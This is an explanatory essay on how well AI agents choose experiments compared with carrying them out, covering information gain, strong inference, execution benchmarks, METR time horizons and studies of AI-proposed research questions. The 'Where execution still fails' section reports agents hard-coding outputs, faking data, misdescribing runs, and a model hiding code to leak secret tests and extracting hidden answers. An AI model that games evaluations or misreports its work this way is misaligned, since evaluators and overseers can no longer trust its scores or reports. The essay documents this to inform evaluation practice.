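# How well AI systems choose experiments, compared with how well they carry them out

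## What choosing an experiment involves

Researchers run experiments to learn things they cannot settle by argument or from the records they already have. Each experiment requires deciding that it is worth doing and then carrying it out. For most of the history of science the same laboratory did both, so there was little reason to measure the two abilities separately.

AI agents can now implement and run most experiments that someone describes to them, but they are less reliable at deciding which experiments are worth the effort. An agent is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text and code) that works through many steps using tools such as a computer, a code runner or laboratory equipment. Execution means carrying out an experiment whose question, procedure and measure of success someone else has specified. Experiment planning means deciding which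 question to test, which experiment to test it with, what resources to use, and what to do after the result.

### Benzene, with and without instructions

Nineteenth-century chemists pictured benzene as a ring of six carbon atoms, each holding one hydrogen atom, and wanted to know how the carbons were bonded to each other. In the simplest drawing, single and double bonds alternate around the ring. The rival idea was that all six bonds are alike.

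A chemist might be told to replace two of a compound's hydrogen atoms with two different groups of atoms, separate every distinct compound that results, and count them. This takes skill because reactions yield mixtures, the products resemble one another, and a careless chemist will miss one. But the chemist can do it perfectly without knowing what the count is for.

Without the instruction, the chemist has only the question about the bonds. The chemist might think of measuring the bonds directly, but no instrument of the time could do that. According to the biophysicist John Platt's *Strong Inference* (1964), X-ray and infrared measurements confirmed benzene's symmetry some 50 years after chemists had inferred it. Weighing the products to the milligram would give precise numbers but wouldn't help decide between the two arrangements. The chemist has to notice that the arrangements predict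 different numbers of compounds. Once one group is attached at a corner of the ring, a second can go on any of the other five. If the bonds alternate, those five positions all differ, because the neighbour on one side is across a double bond and the neighbour on the other side is across a single one. Five compounds should then exist. If the bonds are alike, the left and right halves of the ring mirror each other, and only three of the five positions are distinct. Chemists found three compounds. Platt called this "a matter of logical alternatives", in which the quantity of product hardly mattered.

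### The research loop

The benzene case runs through a sequence that most experimental work shares, though working scientists skip steps and double back.

| Step | In the benzene case | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How do the bonds in the ring lie? | Planning |
| Hypotheses | They alternate, or they are all alike | Planning |
| Candidate experiments | Measure the bonds, weigh the products, count the compounds | Planning |
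| Choice | Count the compounds | Planning |
| Execution | Make, separate and count them | Execution |
| Interpretation | Three compounds, so a fixed alternation is wrong | Planning |
| Next choice | Look for a structure that makes the bonds alike, and test it | Planning |

Interpreting results falls between execution and planning. Recording three compounds is the last step of execution. Deciding whether a fourth was missed, and what the count rules out, is part of planning because it determines what happens next.

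The loop matters because each choice can use the results of earlier ones. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), a review of statistical methods for choosing experiments, describes the same cycle more briefly: choose the design that should be most informative, run it, update beliefs, and choose again. According to the review, this usually works better than fixing every design at the start.

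*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates misrealized experiments, in which the apparatus did something other than what the plan called for, from misselected ones, which spent effort on the wrong thing. Either can produce a disappointing result and lower a single overall score, so neither the result nor the score is enough to tell whether the choice of experiment or its execution went wrong. Choosing and carrying out experiments can also be fully separate jobs, as when a person selects every experiment and a laboratory robot follows a script.

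### What makes an experiment meaningful

A meaningful experiment is informative, important and feasible. Its result could change what people believe or do about a question that matters, and running it takes an acceptable amount of time and money.

An experiment is informative only if nobody can predict its outcome for certain. Rainforth and colleagues observe that there would otherwise be no need to run it. The outcome must also depend on which hypothesis is true. A coin toss is unpredictable, but we learn nothing about benzene from it. Weighing the products fails this second requirement.

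An experiment can be highly informative but unimportant. For example, a chemist could establish beyond doubt which of two bottles a colleague opened first, but the answer would change almost nobody's beliefs or actions in a way that matters.

Feasibility depends on money, time, equipment and available techniques. Measuring benzene's bonds directly would have been informative and important, but it was impossible. Platt describes a much more feasible experiment, a crucial test of whether certain particle reactions conserve mirror symmetry. Three physicists thought of it over supper, had rearranged their apparatus by midnight, and by four in the morning had the signal showing that symmetry fails. When each run is expensive, more of the effort goes into planning. Platt attributes the physicists' habit of having a strong group debate every experiment beforehand partly to the million-dollar cost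 of operating accelerators.

All three tests are matters of degree, and a researcher often has to do worse on one to do better on another. Informativeness has the best-developed mathematics of the three.

### Expected information gain

The British statistician Dennis Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took a measure that Claude Shannon had devised for communication and applied it to experiments. The measure is entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. For a test that comes out positive with probability p, the entropy is

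H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The expected information gain of an experiment is how much it should reduce uncertainty between the hypotheses, averaged over the results it might produce. An equivalent form is easier to calculate:

expected information gain = entropy of the outcome − average entropy of the outcome once the true hypothesis is known.

The first term measures the experimenter's total uncertainty about the result. The second measures the noise, which is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the truth. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is right. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby et al., 2011) describes the best test as the one whose outcome the hypotheses disagree about most.

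Take two hypotheses, A and B, which are equally likely, and two tests that could help to decide between them.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result if A is true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a positive result if B is true | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Overall chance of a positive result | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the outcome (bits) | 0.610 | 1.000 |
| Average entropy once the hypothesis is known (bits) | 0.595 | 0.469 |
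| Expected information gain (bits) | about 0.014 | about 0.53 |

For Test 1, the entropy of the result is 0.469 bits if A is true and 0.722 bits if B is true, an average of 0.595, so nearly all the uncertainty about the result is noise. A positive result raises the probability of A from 50% to about 53%. A negative result would lower it to 33%, but negatives occur only 15% of the time. After Test 2, the probability of A is either 90% or 10%.

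Test 2 gives roughly 37 times as much information as Test 1, so it is still the better choice at ten times the cost. Ten independent runs of Test 1 for the same money would give a little less than 0.14 bits, because each repeat partly duplicates the ones before it. Test 2 costs less per bit until its price reaches about 37 times that of Test 1.

The two tests look identical to anyone who thinks only about hypothesis A, because each will come out positive nine times in ten if A is true. A researcher who believes A could run Test 1, get a positive result, and feel that the theory had passed. The tests differ only in the row for B. Whether a test is worth running depends on what the rival hypothesis predicts, so a researcher with no rival in mind can't tell which one to choose.

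The benzene experiment is noiseless if the chemist makes no mistakes. Each hypothesis then determines the count exactly, so the second term of the formula is zero. If the two arrangements start out equally likely, the experiment yields one bit of information.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation takes as given a list of hypotheses, a probability for each, and the chance of every outcome under each hypothesis. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as the assumed model matches the process that generates the data. They say this dependence is arguably unavoidable, since the experimenter is reasoning about data that do not exist yet, and they advise using rules of thumb where nobody can build an accurate model.

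The gap shows up even in benzene. August Kekulé, who had proposed the ring, suggested in 1872 that its single and double bonds keep changing places. If they switch too quickly for chemists to separate the variants, his idea also predicts three compounds. Counting compounds therefore can't distinguish equal bonds from rapidly swapping ones. The calculation that gave a full bit used a list of only two hypotheses, and more careful arithmetic would not have added the third.

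The formula also doesn't measure whether the hypotheses matter. Lindley meant it for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that the original rationale was not based on decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, and that José Bernardo provided a decision-theoretic one in 1979. In Bernardo's justification, accurate belief has value whatever its subject, so a bit of information about the bottles on the shelf counts as much as a bit about the cause of a disease.

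*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) proves that measurements can provide a lot of information overall but almost none about what a researcher wants to predict. Suppose a researcher wants to predict an unknown curve between 0 and 1 and may measure it anywhere, under a model in which distant parts of the curve are almost unrelated. Measurements at many far-off, widely spaced points can provide unlimited information about the whole curve, while their information about the stretch from 0 to 1 shrinks towards zero. The problem also appeared in the paper's experiments. When the standard criterion chose training examples from larger pools of data, the trained model became less accurate, because larger pools held more obscure examples and the criterion favoured them.

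Their remedy is to measure information about the predictions one wants to make, which helped across a range of datasets. Information theory can therefore be used for more than seeking novelty, since the formula can be applied to almost any quantity a researcher names. But the researcher still has to choose the question, which becomes an input to the calculation.

### Strong inference

Platt's essay deals with the missing list of hypotheses. It argues that some fields advance much faster than others mainly because their scientists habitually use a method of reasoning he called strong inference. A scientist comes up with several alternative hypotheses, designs a crucial experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carries it out cleanly, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. The result is a branching tree in which each experiment determines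 which branch to follow. Platt wrote that the blackboards of the molecular biologists Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner in Cambridge were commonly covered with such trees, with the newest result on the top line, two or three explanations below it, and then the experiments that could distinguish between them.

For everyday use, Platt recommended "The Question", which means asking what experiment could disprove a theory whenever one hears a theory, and what hypothesis an experiment disproves whenever one hears an experiment. He also borrowed a warning from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who wrote in the 1890s that a scientist with a single explanation grows attached to it, as a parent does to a child, and begins to press the facts to fit. Holding several hypotheses at once spreads that attachment among them, and it also supplies the row for B.

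At a 1958 conference that Platt recounts, the physicist Leo Szilard argued that thinking before experimenting saves time. He said that a problem like how cells make proteins can take 50 years if you do "stupid experiments" and finish one a year, but if you stop to think, you will find only about five ways it could work, and a few experiments will distinguish them.

Platt's account is a thin explanation of why some fields move faster than others. His evidence is a series of successes, mostly from two fields he picked because they were moving fast, and he didn't count the people who drew logical trees and got nowhere. He conceded that the nature of a field plays a part, and that the grand syntheses of Newton and Maxwell stand outside any method. He also overstated the need for exclusion when he called any conclusion reached without it insecure. Test 2, for example, excludes neither A nor B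 but is still by far the better test.

The narrower point still holds, and the formula supports it. If all the hypotheses assign the same probability to each outcome, the expected information gain is zero, however laborious the experiment. Platt also acknowledged that the difficulty lies in thinking up the hypotheses and the crucial experiment, both of which require what he called "intellectual inventions". Strong inference is a disciplined way to use such inventions quickly, but it offers no procedure for coming up with them.

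### Important problems and research taste

In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, the Bell Labs mathematician Richard Hamming said that average scientists play safe and work on problems they do not believe are important, so they are unlikely to do important work. For Hamming, an important problem must have large consequences, and the scientist must also have a "reasonable attack", some way to begin. He did not count time travel and antigravity as important problems, despite their enormous potential consequences, because nobody had such an attack. On this view, importance and feasibility cannot be judged separately. Hamming estimated that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and wait for an attack to turn up.

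Researchers, particularly in machine learning, use the term "research taste" for the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The judgement must be made before the outcomes are known, since almost anyone can pick out the good experiments afterwards. Some writers define the term narrowly, such as the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah (2021), whose *Research Taste Exercises* describes it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Others, such as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) in *TasteVal*, include all the planning in the research loop. *TasteVal* tests AI models' research judgement, but it fixes the problem and measures only the rest of the planning.

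They measure experimental taste, the part of research taste that covers designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them once the problem is fixed. This division follows Hamming's two requirements fairly closely. Deciding that benzene's bonds were worth studying is a choice of problem, while seeing that a count of compounds would settle the matter is a choice of attack. Someone could be excellent at choosing an attack while relying on a supervisor to choose the problem.

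The two also differ in how quickly a person can learn them. The flaws in a poorly designed experiment often become clear within days. Testing whether a research idea was good can take months, Olah points out, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on problem choice each year. Olah's exercises mostly provide quicker but noisier feedback, such as having a respected mentor rate each idea on a list from 1 to 10. Such a rating measures agreement with the mentor, and the mentor may be wrong. The computer scientist Christian Szegedy, whose reply Olah reprints, recalled that most of his errors came from heeding criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everybody called useless. Olah saw a good deal of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, because people whose mentors were right to call their ideas useless are seldom asked for advice.

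## Carrying out an experiment someone else has specified

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, becomes more accurate if it also trains on mirror images of its pictures. The researcher writes a specification for an agent, covering the pictures to use, the type of network, and ten training runs, five with mirror images and five without. The measure is average accuracy on pictures the classifier has never seen.

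| Step | What the agent does | What the specification supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Works out what differs between the two groups of runs | The question and the comparison |
| Write code | Adds mirror images to the training pictures and leaves the test pictures alone | The method |
| Set up the machine | Installs software, downloads the pictures, reserves a processor | The pictures, the network and the computing budget |
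| Run | Tries a short run, then launches all ten | The number and length of runs |
| Debug | Finds out why a run crashed or why accuracy is stuck | At best, a known result to compare with |
| Record | Saves ten accuracies | The measure |
| Report | Compares the two averages | The stopping point |

The agent still has to use judgement when debugging, because nobody can list in advance everything that will break. But the researcher has already done the planning, and deciding when to stop is a larger part of that than it looks. Suppose the two averages differ by 0.2 percentage points, while repeated runs of the same set-up vary by 0.5. Someone then has to decide whether to do more runs, try other pictures or drop the idea, but the agent's task ends after ten runs, and it can correctly report that the difference is too small to interpret.

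Few specifications are this complete. Agents often work from a published paper, and Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that a paper omits much of the research behind it. The agent has to fill in the rest.

### What the benchmarks provide and what they leave open

Tests of execution differ mainly in how much the agent must fill in. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes experiments from machine-learning papers and removes the scripts that produced the results. *PaperBench* (Giulio Starace and colleagues, 2025) has the agent replicate a whole paper from scratch, while Replica, a set of tasks by Falck and colleagues, has it recreate a single figure. *RECLAIM* (2026) requires the agent to match a published result within a fixed amount of time on graphics processors (GPUs).

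| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must work out |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-Bench | The question, an outline of the method, and the authors' code with key scripts missing | The detailed design, the missing code and the conclusion |
| PaperBench | The paper, without the authors' code | All the code, and details that the paper omits |
| Replica | The paper with one figure blanked out, one hour, and a seventh of a GPU | The code, and how to shrink the experiment without changing what it tests |
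| RECLAIM | The paper, its supplement, links to released materials, and the result to match | The settings that produce the result, and how to spend the GPU time |

AI agents carried out experiments poorly in early 2025. Kon and colleagues built 461 tasks from 51 papers and divided them into 12,737 items covering the design, the code and the conclusion. A language model graded the items against the original work, and a separate program checked whether the agent's code ran on a clean machine. Agents scored 20% to 35% on individual aspects such as design or code, but the best agent got everything right, with code that ran, on only 0.5% of tasks.

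An all-or-nothing score makes agents look further from success than they are. The average task has about 28 items. An agent that got each item right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 24% of tasks, and one that did so 99% of the time would complete about 76%. Small gains in reliability on each item can therefore raise the completion rate from near zero to a useful level, so the 0.5% is a poor guide to what later models can do.

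PaperBench gives credit for partial work. Starace and colleagues wrote a grading scheme for each of its 20 papers, with help from the papers' own authors. Each scheme is a tree of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the schemes contain 8,316 criteria in total. The best agent in the original test, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21%. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours, against 27% for OpenAI's o1. Since skilled people also scored below half, a low score partly reflects how demanding the task is. PaperBench also has a cheaper variant, used in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), in which the grader reads the code without anyone running it, so a good score is weak evidence that the experiment works.

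AI agents still had difficulty replicating results from papers in 2026. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, describes frontier agents as largely unable to reproduce the target results in several successors to PaperBench, although some of those tests date from 2025.

Falck and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to replicate figures from papers while delegating the coding to GPT-5.5 through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Faraday outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks, and on 60% of tasks from scientific papers of a kind it had not trained on. GPT-5.5 wrote code in both cases, so Faraday's lead over GPT-5.5 came from directing the work better, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in direction. Faraday more often built the mechanism that a paper described, whereas the larger models sometimes hard-coded the output,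 and it scaled experiments down more faithfully. One reason for caution is that the judge was also GPT-5.5, and Faraday had been trained on its scores. However, human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge had scored it higher.

### How long a task agents can finish

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures execution by task length. It collects self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run an agent six times on each task and fit a curve to the results. The curve has the form

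p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. If b is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. The horizon describes how difficult a task is, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

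In the January version of the test (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour and its newer Claude Opus 4.5 had one of about five hours and twenty minutes. METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the test with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. It found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same month, METR (2026) published its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1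 on verifiable tasks, meaning those that a program can score against a fixed measure. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. They designed new evaluations as part of the November update, and METR's staff did not consider a single one useful, Newsroom America reports.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. Human timings are scarce for long tasks. The January version of the test has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

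Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length.

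Ordinary research is also messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, as reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They also succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

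The September and November reports are compatible. An agent can sometimes finish a three-day task and still fail at more than half of the three-hour tasks a researcher gives it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure how far benchmark horizons exceed those in real work. At 80% reliability, Naam's METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from the models' scores on a separate capability index, and because some of the tasks that employees delegate may be impossible. But METR's own research also suggests a gap. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

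The research group Epoch AI found something similar when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Some of that shortfall reflects poor judgement, so it overstates how badly the models carry out tasks.

### Where execution still fails

A crash is the least harmful kind of failure because nobody mistakes it for a result. Crashes were common in EXP-Bench, where Kon and colleagues found badly configured software in 29.4% of cases and script errors in 23.8%. The agent left out an essential component of the code even more often, in 39.7% of cases.

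Code that runs but tests the wrong thing is harder to catch than code that crashes. In the classifier example, an agent might add mirror images to both groups of runs by mistake. All ten runs would finish, the accuracies would look normal, and the agent would report that mirroring makes no difference. Kon and colleagues measured how often code ran and how often it was also right for the experiment. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 33.2% of the code they checked ran, but only 14.9% ran and was right. With Amazon's Nova Pro, 26.8% ran and none of it was right.

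A report can also misdescribe what the code did, for example by claiming to average five runs when the agent finished only one. Kon and colleagues used a monitoring program to search the agents' logs for fake or hard-coded data. In Replica, the judge receives the code, its history and a full record of the agent's actions, and can rerun the experiment. Falck and colleagues do not accept a matching figure as sufficient evidence, because an agent could draw the right curve without running the experiment.

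Some agents cheat to raise their scores. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the runs with cheating. Cheating matters most on long tasks, which determine the time horizons of the strongest models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's results, METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

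An automatic score makes execution easy to measure, but a researcher who looks only at the score will miss these three problems. Checking the code against the specification takes some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

### At the laboratory bench

An agent working on a computer can read every error message, repeat a failed step within minutes and undo most mistakes. Carrying out a laboratory protocol, the written procedure for an experiment in biology or chemistry, also requires handling materials and watching what happens to them. Most studies have therefore tested narrower skills than carrying out a whole protocol.

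*BioProBench* (2025), by Liu, Lv and colleagues, used about 27,000 published biology protocols to test 12 models. The best models answered roughly 70% of questions about a protocol correctly, but they had much more trouble putting shuffled steps back in order and writing a protocol themselves.

Models did better at troubleshooting. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, with access to the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

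Much less of that skill carried over to people doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) was a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on a sequence of standard laboratory tasks. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the full sequence, compared with 6.6% of the other group. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

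The contrast probably arises because a written troubleshooting question already contains the important observation, while a novice has to notice that the cells look wrong, realise that it matters and describe it to the model. Failures at these steps lead to the misrealized experiments that Xu and colleagues distinguish from badly chosen ones, and better advice can't prevent all of them.

Both studies used models from 2025, and trained technicians would probably benefit more from the advice than novices did. Even so, the evidence that agents follow procedures reliably comes from computational tasks that are clearly specified and limited in length. There is less evidence on laboratory work, and the results are more mixed.

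## Choosing the question

In the tests of execution, someone else had already chosen the question. Agents can also propose questions quickly, but it is harder to tell whether those questions are good, because no program can check them the way it checks code, and experts often disagree about them. Most studies therefore compare models' questions with ones that scientists have chosen.

### From the literature to a question

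A model usually starts from published papers. Some systems give it a few titles and abstracts, and others let it search tens of thousands of papers. It looks for something the papers leave unanswered, writes candidate questions that extend or combine what it has read, and then filters them, often with help from a second model.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, ran this process five times and released the records. A person set the area in a sentence or two, in this case societal problems that an agent can study with open data. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol then followed written instructions:

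1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind and mark them as obvious.
2. List at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, and describe what each one makes possible without using its name.
3. Look for people outside computer science who could not judge something because they lacked that capability, check that public data exist, and write at least twelve more questions.
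4. Put every question through six checks, including whether the result already follows from definitions and which decision each possible answer would change.
5. Search for earlier work on the top five, try out the top three briefly, and score every question from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as impact, novelty and feasibility.
6. Send the top five to a different model for criticism, re-score if necessary, and pick the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

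The checks cover much the same criteria as the definition of a meaningful experiment, but the agent judges its own questions against them. Over the five runs it wrote 77 questions, and it took 33 to 72 minutes per run to choose one. It discarded most of the others because it could not get the technology, no public data could confirm the answer, or someone had already done the work. In one run it dropped its second-highest-scoring question, whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because it could not access the software. The critic never changed which question the agent chose, but it changed how the agent measured the answer in every run.

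The five runs could not see one another, but all of them listed AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind dataset that condenses a year of satellite images into numbers for each patch of land, and four of the five chosen studies used it. The person's sentence about the research area also had a large effect. Early in development, the instructions set the field as computer science, and in one run 7 of 15 candidates concerned things like storage and caching. The instructions limited these same things in the run itself, so the agent seems to have taken its topics from its own working conditions. After Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about societal problems. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so the sentence may not account for the whole shift.

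Models from two other companies reviewed the finished papers. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they concluded that a reader could partly guess the main result from how the agent had set up the study, which limits how informative the experiment can be. Fujimura thinks the system is weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and is still unknown. AI reviewers are a poor substitute for experts, but they had no obvious reason to be harsher on this point than on others.

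When proposing research ideas, models rely heavily on combining earlier work. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) reconstructed four to eight earlier studies behind the central idea of each of 11,683 papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies and proposed their own ideas. One of the nine, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the ideas, including its own, by the kind of gap they addressed. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas were based on connecting separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The human papers more often set out to explain or measure something, or to extend a result to new conditions. The task itself probably widens the difference, since giving models several papers and telling them to look for gaps across them encourages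 them to connect the papers.

### Staying close to the sources

Combining known ideas could still lead somewhere new. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured how far agents' ideas move from the papers they start with. They gave agents five related papers and asked for a new idea. Using five agent designs and five language models, they collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. They compared these with later papers by human researchers that cited at least one of the five starting papers.

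To measure distance, a program places each text in a space where texts on similar subjects lie close together. On average, the agents' ideas lay 0.322 from the centre of their five starting papers, and the later human papers lay 0.410 from it. The agents' ideas were also more alike, with an average distance of 0.554 between two ideas in the same research area, compared with 0.599 for human papers. The prompts had asked for novelty, and one had asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Only 10.5% of the agents' ideas contained a research question absent from the five papers, while 90.4% contained a new method.

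Part of the difference in distance comes from the set-up. A human paper counts as a follow-up if it cites any one of the five papers, even for a minor point, while the agent is given all five. Four of the five language models were fairly small, with downloadable weights, but the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced ideas that were even more alike (0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers).

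Tang and Yang also estimated that agents' ideas fall in less influential areas of research, but the evidence for this is much weaker. An idea has no citations, so they used the citation scores of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this method on real papers, the correlation between a paper's own citations and those of its neighbours was only 0.155. GPT-5.4's ideas also scored as well as the human papers on this measure.

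Models that reason at length before answering may be less repetitive. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the scientific puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal review), mostly in biology and medicine. They gave 26 models each puzzle and its background, but not the authors' hypotheses, and asked the models to propose their own. Models that answer directly produced similar hypotheses, while those from reasoning models were as varied as the authors'. Because the models were given the puzzles, the study didn't test whether they would choose varied questions.

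### Hypotheses that expect nothing to happen

Bao and colleagues also looked for null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, for example that a popular supplement does not improve sleep. Scientists often state "no effect" only as a statistical hypothesis they hope to reject, and models handle this convention well. The study counted only the rarer cases where the researcher predicts no effect. Researchers did this in 0.8% of papers, and every model did it far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where researchers had proposed a null, no model did. Giving the models the papers' introductions or access to web search did not remove the gap.

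Even authors seldom predict a null result, so the difference affects fewer than one paper in a hundred. But such papers can be valuable because they can stop other people from pursuing an effect that isn't there. A model that never considers that there is probably no effect also misses one of the rival hypotheses that make a test informative.

Models are also weak at screening hypotheses, so a system that relies on one to filter its ideas can let many poor ones through. Bao and colleagues had models rate hypotheses on the same scale that scientists used. The models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while experts rated weak ideas harshly, and no model's ratings correlated with the experts' above 0.35. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' own.

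### Good designs for weaker questions

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tried to judge a question separately from the study designed to answer it. Their test, SnyderBench, uses James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's PhD advisor, as its standard. They gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 Snyder papers as examples of good taste. Each model then tried 15 times to propose a causal study of American politics, which yielded more than 260 usable proposals.

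AI models and doctoral students in American politics graded the proposals by comparing each one with a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They first chose the one whose design would answer its question more convincingly, then the one that would teach more about something important if nobody knew the answers yet.

The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. Such states differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what the policy caused. From January 2026, almost all new frontier models produced better designs than Snyder's. They had begun to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule separates otherwise similar people or places. But graders still found most models' questions substantially less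 valuable than Snyder's.

The comparison probably favors the models on design, because many of the papers are decades old, and economists and political scientists have since become stricter about causal evidence. A proposal also never has to deal with data that turn out to be incomplete. The comparison probably underrates the models' questions, because highly cited papers are the ones whose questions turned out well, and Hall and Myers compared them with every usable attempt by a model.

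The human graders also did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person asked it, but that fits badly with their test, since the graders did not know who had asked each question. Perhaps the graders care about different things in politics, in which case a model has no clear standard to aim for.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) came to almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that models are fairly good at finding the directions a field is pursuing but bad at turning them into concrete approaches. They collected the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, and agents built on six models searched it and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

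For each 2026 paper, a program retrieves the five most similar proposals. A language model then judges whether any of them shares the paper's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan. Each of these five parts has the weight

w = −log₂ p,

where p is the fraction of human papers that find a match on that part among other human papers. If half of them do, a match counts for 1. If only one in 32 does, it counts for 5. The score is the share of the total weight that the proposals cover.

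Human papers seldom match one another either, so Zhong and colleagues measured a human level by scoring the 2026 papers against each other. It ranged from 10.5% to 13.9% depending on the area. On average the models reached 18% of the human level, and 26% on the literature they cited. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

The claim that models find the right directions is based on coarse labels. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and one area, Zhong and colleagues tagged each idea with a task and a method. Agents that could read one another's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods that people worked on, and about half of the task-method combinations. But on specific problems, the model matched only 2% to 3% of human papers in that area, while the human papers matched one another 19% of the time.

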